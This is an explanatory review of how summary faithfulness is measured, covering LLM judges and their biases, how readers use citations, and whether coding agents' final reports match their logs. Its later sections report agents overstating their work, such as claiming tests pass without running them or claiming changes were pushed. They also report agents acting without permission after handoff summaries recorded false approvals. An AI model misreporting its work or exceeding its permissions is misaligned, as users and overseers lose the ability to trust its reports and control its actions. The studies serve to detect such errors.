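For most judges, the mean matched the human labels at least as well as the minimum did, a pattern that Zhang and colleagues call *averaging bias*. The minimum would have matched perfectly if people had applied the strict rule and the judges had made no mistakes. For the last two columns, an annotator reviewed up to 25 summaries per benchmark that people had labelled faithful but all five judges had faulted, and confirmed 50% to 89% of the flagged sentences as errors.

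Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm turns the minimum from 1 to 0 but barely moves the mean. The researchers calculated that the judges would have to misjudge 17.5% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and about 32% on AggreFact-Other for this to happen. On the other two benchmarks, no error rate below 50% would be enough. When checked against hand labels for 100 summaries, the judges had error rates of 10% to 29%, each below the relevant threshold. However, on AggreFact-CNN, the margins of error for all five judges extend past the threshold.

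Zhang and colleagues did the annotation themselves, and they acknowledge that the manual review was small and that stronger models might give more reliable sentence verdicts. Over half the sentences they sampled from AggreFact-Other were fragments or otherwise unclear. In HaluEval, the "faithful" summaries are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, so the label may reflect where a summary came from rather than a reader's overall impression.

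A further test avoids that problem by using labels that people gave to about 10,000 single sentences. Software split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and averaging the claims' scores again beat taking the lowest score in all ten comparisons. All five judges faulted 14% of the sentences that people had accepted in one collection and 10% in the other. A review of ten such sentences from each collection found real errors in four from the first and five from the second. One sentence gave the wrong number for a resolution, and another called a vote "unanimous" although the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". If those tiny samples are typical, about one in twenty of the sentences that people accepted contained an error.

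Averaging bias can make a lenient checker rank above a more accurate one. Suppose that 60 of 100 summaries have no errors, 20 have one small error that people overlooked, and 20 are plainly bad. A perfectly strict checker rejects 40 and agrees with the human labels on 80. A lenient checker that accepts any summary whose sentences are mostly supported could agree on all 100. This may partly explain why averaging sentence scores matched human labels better than taking the lowest score in the SummaC experiments. Models trained on such labels may also learn to be lenient.

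### Why plain accuracy is misleading

Cheng and colleagues chose the two LLM judges for FACTS Grounding by testing several models and two prompts against human ratings of 320 responses. People had rated 252 of the responses grounded and 68 ungrounded, so a program that labeled every response grounded would be right 78.8% of the time. Nine of the 13 combinations of model and prompt in the published table were less accurate than that.

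The researchers therefore ranked the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which gives both classes equal weight. The F1 score for a class is twice the number of responses the judge correctly put in that class, divided by the number the judge put there plus the number people put there. The counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 | Always "grounded" |
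|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded responses accepted (of 252) | 210 | 183 | 252 |
| Ungrounded responses rejected (of 68) | 33 | 46 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 71.6% | 78.8% |
| F1 for "grounded" | 84.5% | 80.1% | 88.1% |
| F1 for "ungrounded" | 46.2% | 50.3% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | 65.3% | 65.2% | 44.1% |

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 75 responses, 33 of them correctly. People rejected 68, so the model's F1 for "ungrounded" is 2 × 33/(75 + 68), or 46.2%. It missed 35 of the 68 ungrounded responses. The two chosen judges were the best available, but more than half of each one's rejections were wrong.

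The most accurate combination of model and prompt was Gemini 1.5 Pro with the older prompt, at 80.9%, but it caught only 10 of the 68 ungrounded responses. The prompt can matter as much as the model. With the older prompt, GPT-5 caught 19 ungrounded responses and wrongly rejected 18 grounded ones. With a slightly different prompt, those numbers rose to 46 and 69.

These figures also help explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by about 15 points between the two versions of the benchmark. With the older prompt, the three original judges would have passed an average of 86% of the 320 responses. The new pair passes 70%, and people passed 79%, so the old scores were probably too high and the new ones too low.

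### Correcting a measured error rate

A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Let *e* be the true share of ungrounded responses, *c* the share of ungrounded responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of grounded responses that it wrongly rejects. The judge will then reject a share

*m* = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, *c* is 33/68 (48.5%) and *f* is 42/252 (16.7%). For GPT-5, *c* is 67.6% and *f* is 27.4%. If those rates held for every model, the two judges would produce the following results.

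| True share ungrounded | Gemini 2.5 Flash rejects | GPT-5 rejects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 27.4% | 22.0% |
| 5% | 18.3% | 29.4% | 23.8% |
| 20% | 23.0% | 35.4% | 29.2% |
| 50% | 32.6% | 47.5% | 40.1% |

A model that never added anything unsupported would score only about 78%. The leading models score 74% to 76%, so they may be much closer to perfect than their scores suggest. The judges also shrink the differences between models, so a true gap of ten points appears as three or four.

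The formula can be turned around to recover the true rate:

*e* = (*m* − *f*)/(*c* − *f*)

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this 1978 correction from medical screening to LLM judges. They write it in terms of correct answers, but the formula is the same. Estimating *c* and *f* requires a *calibration set*, a sample that people have labelled. In the simulations, the usual margin of error around the raw score almost never included the true value. A margin that also allowed for uncertainty in *c* and *f* included it about 95% of the time, as it should.

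The correction is least precise when errors are rare. Suppose 2% of a system's claims are unsupported, and a checker catches 80% of them but wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims. It will flag 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.5% of all claims. That is more than three times the true rate, and three quarters of the flags will be false alarms. The correction gives (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), which is 2%. But if the calibration set had given a false-alarm rate of 3% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would be 4.5%, and at 6.5% it would be zero. Estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labelled claims.

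When the judge is weak, it can be better to have people rate the model's responses directly than to use human labels to correct the judge's verdicts. By Lee and colleagues' formula, correcting Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts would give a margin of error about three times as wide as using the same number of human labels to rate responses from the model being evaluated. However, correction could save a lot of labelling overall, because the same calibration set could serve many models.

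### Judges that treat models differently

Reusing a calibration set works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Two LLM judges marked the answers, and the table shows Gemma's lead estimated from their verdicts.

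| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| The same correction, separately for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separately for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and a shared correction made the error worse. The correction divides by *c* − *f*, which for Mistral Large was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it greatly magnified small mistakes. Calibrating each model separately removed the false confidence, but the margins of error were too wide to be useful. PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust them, put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each model and to make weaker claims when those rates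 differ, rather than look for the formula that gives the most favourable answer.

A checker's error rates could easily differ between summarizers too. A summary that copies its source's sentences is easy to check, but one that calculates from patient counts that 55% of those on the drug reported less pain will cause more false alarms, because some checkers can't do the division. Correcting both summarizers' scores with the same false-alarm rate would penalize the second summarizer for a correct inference.

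Judges may also favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues cite research by Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) on this *self-preference*, and use judges from two companies to reduce it. Averaging the judges' scores reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If each judge gave its own company's models six extra points, Google's and OpenAI's models would each gain three points on the final score, and Anthropic's would gain none. To measure self-preference, researchers would need to use human labels to compare each judge's error rates on its own company's responses with its error rates on other companies' responses, but the FACTS validation gives only one set of error rates for all 320 responses.

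A judge's bias toward its own model family isn't always the main problem. In Fiedler's biology test, the Gemma judge's raw verdicts underestimated the Gemma model's lead by 16.3 points and the Mistral judge's verdicts underestimated it by 17.5, so any such bias was small compared with the errors both judges made.

### Judges that receive only part of the evidence

Using a judge model from another company won't help if the software gives it the wrong text. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (Cochran, 2026) compared two ways for a model to answer questions about 24 research papers. One system searched the papers for relevant passages, and the other browsed a wiki that a model had written from the papers in advance. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the answers and split them into claims, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the cited text supported each claim.

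The first version of the paper reported a large advantage for the wiki, with 40% of its cited claims supported, against 19% for the search system. But the scoring script had kept only the first 1,500 characters of each cited passage. The wiki excerpts, which averaged about 430 characters, lost nothing. The search passages averaged about 2,500, and the cut affected 128 of the search system's 132 cited claims. Cochran corrected the error and reran the same judge on the same claims.

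| System and evidence | Verdicts changed from the first run | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Search, first run (cut passages) | – | 18.9% |
| Search, second run (cut passages) | 19 of 132 | 22.7% |
| Search, full passages | 57 of 132 | 53.8% |
| Wiki, first run | – | 40.2% |
| Wiki, second run (same text) | 24 of 241 | 41.5% |

With full passages, the search system came out ahead. The second run with cut passages rules out chance variation in the judge's answers as the explanation for the change. In that run, the judge gave the same verdict on 86% of the claims even though most of its evidence was incomplete, so repeating a check is a poor way to test it.

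A human check exposed the mistake. Two annotators, who didn't know that the claims came from two systems, labelled 100 of them and agreed with each other on 94. The judge had agreed with one annotator on only 54 and with the other on 50. After the correction it agreed on 69 and 65, still below the 70% minimum that Cochran had set in advance. By the annotators' labels, 78% of the search system's claims had support, compared with 78% or 86% of the wiki's, so the sample doesn't show that either system was better.

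A second LLM judge may not be an adequate substitute for people. Cochran also had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate whole answers from 1 to 10. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 for how well the answers connected different papers, but only 0.04 for groundedness. On one question, GPT-5.4 gave the search system 9 and the wiki 6, while Gemini gave them 4 and 10. The judges may have agreed less on groundedness because the instructions defined it more loosely than connecting papers, which meant drawing on at least two of them and so could be counted. Cochran didn't test this explanation by rewording the definitions.

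### Inference and common knowledge

Some disagreements are about what counts as full support. After the correction, the annotators accepted every claim on which they and Cochran's judge still disagreed. The judge had called nearly all of these "partial", meaning that something in the claim went beyond the passage. The judge and the annotators had the same instructions to be strict about this, but in the first run the judge used "partial" for 40 of the 100 claims, while one annotator used it for 10 and the other for 3.

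Experts disagree too. Bao and colleagues found that when FaithBench's annotators worked independently, their agreement was in some cases no better than chance. Discussion raised agreement considerably but didn't settle every case, and where annotators still disagree, any checker's result will contradict at least one of them.

What gets counted can also change which model looks better. In FaithBench, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained unwanted errors, compared with 52% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. When questionable cases and harmless additions are also counted, the rates are 84% for Claude and 66% for Gemini. All these rates are high because the benchmark contains only difficult summaries. A developer might choose Claude if users welcome background knowledge, or Gemini for summarizing contracts.

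Difficult cases also lower checkers' scores. In 2024, Bao and colleagues tested checkers on FaithBench. None had a balanced accuracy above 58%, which is not far above guessing, though the researchers counted questionable cases as errors. Checkers would do better on ordinary summaries, but a high score there is little evidence of how they handle disputed ones.

### What a sound check reports

Suppose a hospital wants to know how often its system adds unsupported details to summaries of drug trials. Software splits its 200 summaries into 4,000 claims. In a sound report, the hospital would state that the score is the share of claims, rather than summaries, that are unsupported, and that the checker received each trial report in full. It would also explain how it treats calculations, such as the 55% figure, and common knowledge, such as the remark about ibuprofen.

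The checker flags 260 claims, or 6.5%. Two people read all the flagged claims and a random sample of 400 that the checker accepted, judging each claim separately and without knowing the checker's verdict. They find real errors in 65 of the flagged claims and two in the sample. Two in 400 is 0.5%, which suggests about 19 missed errors among the 3,740 accepted claims. The estimated total is 84 errors, or 2.1% of all claims.

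The hospital can then report that the checker caught about 77% of the errors (65 of 84) and wrongly flagged about 5% of the supported claims (195 of 3,916). These estimates rest on only two missed errors, and the true number among the accepted claims could be anywhere from two to 67. The hospital should therefore report an error rate for the summaries of between 1.7% and 3.3%, a range that took 660 human judgements to establish instead of 4,000. Before using the same checker to compare this system with another, it would have to repeat the human check on the other system's summaries.

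## Do readers catch unsupported details when sources are shown?

The hospital in the last example had two people compare claims with the trial reports. Most summaries aren't checked this way, and a reader can catch the vomiting error only by following the citation to S5.

### How often readers look

The clearest figures on how often people open sources come from Wikipedia and predate AI summaries. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) found that readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page loads (0.56% on desktop and 0.13% on mobile). Of the 24 million web addresses cited in English Wikipedia, 93% got no clicks during the month of the study. Many visitors probably had no reason to check anything, but summaries have casual readers too. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less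 likely to click on the links that followed.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was just a number, and hovering over it showed a web address. Participants hovered over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%). About 42% of the people who were shown citations checked at least one.

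The 9.8% figure is a generous estimate of how often people read a source, because it counts everyone who saw an address, whether or not they read the page. Wikipedia's readers hovered over footnotes nearly five times as often as they clicked on references. If the same ratio held here, a rough guess is that participants opened a source for about 2% of the answers.

Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked, probably because people check what they already doubt. This works well when the errors look doubtful, but an unsupported detail like "vomiting" looks plausible in a report on side effects. If a summary has two plausible-looking errors and the reader checks one claim in ten at random, the reader will miss both about 81% of the time (0.9²), even if every check is accurate.

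### Trust in citations that don't fit

In that experiment, 87 of the 197 people who were shown citations got deliberately irrelevant ones, taken at random from other participants' questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and five citations raised it no more than one did.

Random citations raised trust less than valid ones. The two kinds looked identical until someone hovered over them, so the difference probably came from the participants who checked. When people checked random citations, their average trust rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations (7.73). Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, or the people who checked may have been more sceptical from the start. The software chose the "valid" citations by searching Google for the text of each answer and taking the top results. It didn't test whether these results supported the answer,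 so some may not have.

Votes between competing answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) had people compare answers from AI systems that search the web, and estimated the effect of citations on their votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claims and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. These are changes in the log-odds of winning, so one more unit of either kind would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect, which suggests that voters rarely noticed them.

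People who ask about scientific literature seem to be more careful. Users of *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers to such questions, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges of research answers preferred fewer citations from more varied sources, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. But a reader can spot a mismatch without opening a source, so this doesn't show that the judges compared claims with sources. We can't infer from either result how a patient or a juror would treat a citation.

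### What an unchecked error can do

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) studied what happens when a reader misses an error. They began with two 25-second animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction. The only meaningful difference was that one video showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarized each video five times, and 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision.

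According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), every summary had between seven and 21 mistakes, although the prompt specified at least 300 words and no invented facts. 60% of the summaries added things that weren't in the video, such as extra pedestrians. The test covered only two models and two short cartoons, so it can't establish an error rate for video summaries in general. Citations don't reveal omissions, so they would not have shown that the collision was missing.

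In the memory experiment, 328 adults watched one of the videos. One to two days later, they read a summary of it and took a test of 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers had edited AI-written summaries so that some named the wrong road sign, which was the key detail in the test. Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

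Guessing gives 50%, so the second group did no better on this question than people who had never seen the video would. Participants remembered other things well. For example, 96.6% knew whether it was day or night. The 39-point gap may overstate the harm, because an accurate summary could also have reminded some people of a sign they had forgotten.

*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that telling people an AI had written the summary made no difference, and neither did their trust in AI or familiarity with it. A general warning label may do little. However, readers couldn't go back to the source, a video. The study shows that unchecked errors can distort memory, but it doesn't test whether citations would have reduced the effect.

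Asking people to review the text may help somewhat. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues gave 432 people an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and studied how an AI-generated police report affected their memory of it. Errors in such reports could distort both what people remembered and how they saw the incident. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes two safeguards that gave partial protection, one of which was having people actively review the report.

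### Links for sentences that are wrong

A reader who wants to check a summary may find no link on the sentence that most needs one. Ordinary attribution looks for passages that support a sentence, so it has nothing to attach to an unsupported one. If the sentence about vomiting has no citation, the model may have invented it or changed a detail, or the sentence may be correct and the software may have missed the supporting passage. The reader has to go through the whole report to find out.

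*Where Did That Come From?* (Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) proposes *error-tolerant attribution*, which links a summary sentence to whatever in the source is most useful for judging it, even if the sentence is wrong. The paper describes five cases, shown here with the drug trial.

| Case | What the link leads to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A passage that supports the sentence | "The clinic enrolled 120 patients" leads to S1 |
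| Contradiction | A passage that contradicts it | "The clinic paid for the trial" would lead to S6 |
| Near match | A passage that is almost the same | "Left because of vomiting" leads to S5 |
| Expected span | The place where the detail would be if the source had it | "Patients took 20 mg a day" would lead to S2, which mentions the drug but no dose |
| None | Nothing | "Ibuprofen is a common painkiller" |

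Let *D* be the set of source sentences and *g* the summary sentence. The aim is to find the smallest subset *A* of *D* that contains as much as possible of the information needed to judge *g*. For a perfect subset *A*\*,

*I*(*g* ; *D* without *A*\* | *A*\*) = 0

where *I* is conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another once a third is known. In other words, someone who has read *A*\* would learn nothing more about whether *g* is faithful from the rest of the source. A reader could then reject the vomiting claim after seeing S5 alone. With imperfect software this is risky, because a longer report might mention vomiting in a passage that the software missed.

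Ernst and colleagues tested the idea on 300 model-written summaries of interviews and council meetings. Earlier annotators had marked and explained the errors in each summary. Ten trained crowdworkers linked the summary sentences to the source, and two experts then sorted the wrong sentences from 45 of the summaries: 11% were contradictions, 36% were near matches, 36% were expected spans and 17% had no relevant passage. So for nearly half the errors, the reader could compare the wrong detail directly with something similar in the source.

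Four research students checked 76 summary sentences from 30 documents. Two students checked each document, one using plain text and the other using highlights that appeared when the student clicked on a summary sentence. Both could search for keywords. Highlights cut the average time per sentence by 30%, from 108 seconds to 76. Balanced accuracy rose from 78% to 82%, but with so few sentences, the increase could easily be due to chance.

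Ernst and colleagues describe the saving as one for long documents, but the collection's documents average only about 950 words. They expect a larger benefit on longer documents but haven't tested this with people. The highlights were also better than a real product could offer, because the crowdworkers who made them could read an explanation of each error. Even with these highlights, the students made mistakes, mostly on errors that were hard to detect. This fits the averaging bias described earlier, where annotators accepted summaries with small errors.

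A smaller test used highlights chosen by Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the tested models at finding the right sentences (F1 score of 0.61). Two annotators checked summaries of 14 documents. Their time fell from 118 seconds to 86, and their accuracy from 77% to 68%. Gemini's highlights often covered several paragraphs and were harder to follow. The test is too small to show that such highlights make people less accurate, but a developer who measured only time would have missed the drop in accuracy.

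Automated checkers benefited more from the source sentences Gemini picked. When Ernst and colleagues mixed each source with nine unrelated documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku's balanced accuracy was 63%, compared with 73% when it received only Gemini's sentences. Developers can't assume that links that help an automated checker will also help a person.

The links may also help a reader with little time decide what to check first. Passages linked to wrong sentences were more likely to come from late in the document than passages linked to correct ones. They also contained idioms, irony or other non-literal language more often (25% against 9% in a review of ten documents). The first pattern seems to conflict with Wan and colleagues' finding that models summarize the end of long inputs relatively well, but the documents here were short transcripts summarized by older models.

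### What each kind of link leaves to the reader

How much searching a link saves the reader depends on where it leads. The times below include results from Slobodkin and colleagues' experiment, described earlier.

| The link leads to | What the reader still has to do | Time per summary sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A whole document | Find the passage, read it and judge the claim | 47 s |
| Sentences highlighted in the document | Read them with the text around them and judge the claim | 76 s, against 108 s with no links |
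| Selected phrases | Read the phrases, judge the claim and look for missing context | 22 s, against 47 s with links to whole documents |

The experiments used different texts and tasks, so times are comparable only within a row or experiment. Readers weren't slower with sentence links than with document links in any direct test.

*Traceable Text* (2024) tested links from phrases in a summary to passages in its source. With the links, readers answered questions about the two texts faster and more accurately, especially when the summary contained hallucinations. This is the most direct evidence that links help people catch unsupported details, though the study used one kind of source and a narrow kind of question. The task also required participants to look at the source, which most people who read a summary don't have to do.

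Links don't help if they lead to the wrong parts of the source. Ernst and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and colleagues (2023) in which hints chosen by people didn't make annotators faster or more accurate, and the annotators complained that the hints were poor.

Very precise links can hide context. If the claim that the drug reduced pain links only to the words "reported less pain" in S3, the reader won't see the caveat in S4. With a link to the whole report, the reader would take longer to check the claim but would probably see S4, at least in a report this short. A link that opens the report at S3 with the phrase highlighted avoids most of that extra time and keeps S4 in view.

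Links that work in both directions could also help readers notice omissions. Some readers in the *Traceable Text* study started from the source and used the links to find the matching part of the summary. In the drug trial example, a reader who did this would see that nothing in the summary links to S6, and could decide whether it matters that the drug's maker paid for the trial.

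## Can an AI agent's summary of its own work be traced to its log?

An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a file editor or a command line, and choosing each step after getting the result of the last one. Software records every call in a *log*. When the agent finishes, it writes the user a short report, which is often all the user reads. The report is a summary and the log is its source, so a reader can ask whether the log supports each claim.

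Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a program that rejects 29 February as a date. The log of this invented session has eight entries:

- L1: List the project's files.
- L2: Search the project for "February".
- L3: Read dates.py.
- L4: Edit dates.py.
- L5: Read test_dates.py.
- L6: Edit test_dates.py.
- L7: Search test_dates.py for "29".
- L8: List the changed files.

The agent reports:

> I fixed the date bug in dates.py and added a test for it in test_dates.py. I left billing.py unchanged. All tests pass.

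L4 and L6 show that the agent edited the two files, and no entry involves billing.py. But no entry records a test run. In L7, the agent only searched a test file for some text. The tests may well pass, which would make the last sentence true, but the log doesn't support it. The log doesn't support the word "fixed" either, since nobody has tried the new code.

### How much of the log a report mentions

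*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analyzes 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while coding agents worked on the developers' projects. About 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

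The researchers took the agent's last message as its report and had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, list the claims in it. They matched the claims to the log in three ways:

1. If a claim names a file or command, software matches it to the first log entry that contains the name.
2. If a claim says that the agent left something alone, it has support when no log entry touches that thing.
3. For most other claims, the language model acts as an *adjudicator*. It receives the claim and the session's actions, and decides whether any action supports the claim.

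The rules settled 45% of the claims and the adjudicator 53%. *Omission* is then the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim matches) / (all actions in the log)

In the invented session, the claims about dates.py and test_dates.py match one action each, so omission is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. The first rule would match them to L3 and L5, where the agent read the files, instead of L4 and L6, where it edited them. This doesn't change the score, but the matches wouldn't make good citations.

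Average omission was 0.906 across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, meaning that a report's claims matched about one action in eleven. This mostly reflects how short the reports are, because each claim can match only one action. "I updated all twelve forms" would match one edit, and the other eleven would be counted as omitted. A report with four claims about 59 actions can't score below 0.93 (1 − 4/59), and the median score was 0.95.

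A second test measured how much of the log a reader could recover from the report alone. The same small model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. It was told not to add steps just because a competent agent would probably have taken them. The researchers compared its counts for each type with the log, and the average F1 score was 0.202. Here too, much of the low score comes from the reports' brevity. A model that infers four actions and gets all of them right scores 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13, against a log of 59 actions, which is close to the median score of 0.14. An engineer who could assume that agents read files before editing them would presumably recover more.

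Omissions in a report are also a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where this happened, after adjusting for session and report length.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. Agents that stated a plan abandoned 28% of its steps on average. The further the work departed from the plan, the more the report's sequence of actions resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from how the measures are defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the report can't resemble the plan more than it resembles the log. Some correlation would probably appear even if agents ignored their plans when writing their reports.

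### Claims that the log does not support

In one real session from the study, similar to the invented one, an agent reported "All tests pass" after twelve actions, but the only commands among them were text searches through test files. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log ends with commands that only display changes.

About a third of the claims (32%) were about outcomes like these. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that software should link a claim about an action to the call that performed it, and a claim about an outcome to the call that verified it. The software could then mark any outcome that no call had verified, such as "All tests pass" in the invented session.

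The study doesn't establish how common unsupported claims are, because its adjudicator failed a check against human judgement. The researchers judged by hand 99 of the claims the adjudicator had assessed, without seeing its verdicts.

| Hand coding | Adjudicator accepted | Adjudicator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (36) | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported (63) | 37 | 26 |

The adjudicator accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the log didn't support. Overall, it agreed with the hand coding on 56% of claims, an agreement score of 0.19 after allowing for chance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report the procedure's 35.3% rate of unsupported claims but draw no conclusion from it. The sample's 63 in 99 isn't a usable rate either, because the researchers excluded claims that the rules had settled and picked the sample to include every kind of verdict. The omission score is less affected, since a lenient adjudicator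 will mostly match too many claims to actions, which makes omission look lower than it is.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an error rate for reports from the same collection. One researcher compared 435 reports with the logs and conversations that preceded them, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37%. The scores the paper gives for its detector imply that about one claim in five was unfaithful. With nearly six claims per report, over 70% of reports would contain such a claim if errors were independent, so the errors must cluster. Three or more appeared in 57 reports. A user who finds one false claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

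The paper also sorts 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often on the basis of something real. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but it had pushed them to the wrong place. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had covered the previous version. A citation to the tests or the health check would lead to a real log entry that didn't support the claim.

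Agents' admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and improve other agents, compares the agents' final reports with the record of their work. In all nine unsupported reports, the agent claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record.

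Agents that never run the tests may also be less common than these cases suggest. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a study of four coding agents, found that Claude Code and Codex CLI ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps examined. The study still confirmed 13 cases in which an agent claimed more than it had achieved.

Better instructions can make automated checks more accurate. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the log that preceded it, and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. Their own detector, which uses the same model but looks for the kinds of error described above, found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The researchers acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's mistakes.

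Claims that rest on inference are hard to judge here, as they are with documents. In one report, an agent stated that an installation command had created a file. According to the log, the file was missing beforehand and the command succeeded, and creating the file is a normal effect of that command. The annotators accepted the claim, but the detector rejected it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

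### When leaving something out matters

Leaving out an action isn't necessarily an error. The user who wanted the date bug fixed doesn't need to know about L1, and a report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. The omission score also counts leaving out a file listing the same as leaving out the deletion of a folder. A report that mentioned 58 of 59 actions could therefore score very well even if the missing action was the only one the user would have objected to.

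Coverage of the important actions and results matters most. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, 1,148 actions (0.3%) matched a pattern for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A user would learn more from the share of these actions that reports mention than from the overall score. Reports can also omit important results, as in one case from *AgentSWE* where DeepSeek-V4-Flash left out four regressions (results that had got worse) that it had recorded during its work.

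Penalizing only false claims could make such gaps more common. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported adding a tooltip in seven places when it had missed one button. The agent could avoid the error by dropping the whole claim, but then the user wouldn't learn about the six tooltips it did add. The researchers propose testing evaluators on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one too cautious. A good evaluator would give all three the same credit for the work but score the faithful report highest.

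### Summaries that agents write for themselves

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the history of a long task may not fit. The usual remedy is *compaction*, in which the agent summarizes its work so far, the software drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. An error in the summary can then carry into later work, as it can when a system merges partial summaries, and often no person reads the summary before the agent uses it.

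Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studies how these handoff summaries describe permissions. The tasks are artificial office and coding jobs, each with a ledger that records what the agent may do and which actions need approval. An *unsupported restriction* in a summary adds a requirement that doesn't exist, and an *unsupported authorization* treats an action as permitted when it isn't. In one case, Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew his approval, but the summary recorded his approval as conditional.

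Both kinds of error were rare. On new tasks, restrictions appeared in 1.2% of Qwen3-8B's summaries and authorizations in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. These rates are probably underestimates, because the two copies of a Claude model that confirmed the errors read only summaries that a simpler program had flagged, and two people who read a sample found more errors than the Claude copies had. Both models that wrote the summaries are small.

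To test whether the false sentences affected later actions, Chu restored each task to the moment of compaction and ran the next stage four times with the original summary and four times with neutral filler in place of the false sentences. The table shows how often the agent then asked for approval, where the false sentences stated restrictions, or acted without permission, where they stated authorizations.

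| False statement | Original summary | False sentences replaced with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction, tasks used to develop the study | 251 of 256 runs | 151 of 256 |
| Restriction, main test on new tasks | 126 of 148 | 119 of 148 |
| Restriction, follow-up | 121 of 156 | 106 of 156 |
| Authorization, two follow-ups combined | 24 of 120 | 7 of 120 |
| Authorization, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 |

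Removing a false approval from a summary seems to prevent some unauthorized actions. In the two follow-up sets combined, replacing other sentences in the same summaries had no such effect (25 of 120), and agents that kept their full history never acted without permission. But Chu combined the sets after seeing the results, all the improvement came from one model on four kinds of task, and the drop in the later set was smaller and could be due to chance.

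The evidence on restrictions is weaker. The large effect in the development tasks didn't recur in the main test, and the follow-up result depends heavily on a few tasks. One likely reason is that many of the later restrictions began with a rejected request. In these cases, an agent had asked to publish to the wrong place, and its summary turned the refusal into a general need for approval. Removing that sentence still left the next stage without information about where it could publish. Adding the true permission cut requests for approval to 43 of 148 runs in the main test, although violations of other rules rose from 8 to 18.

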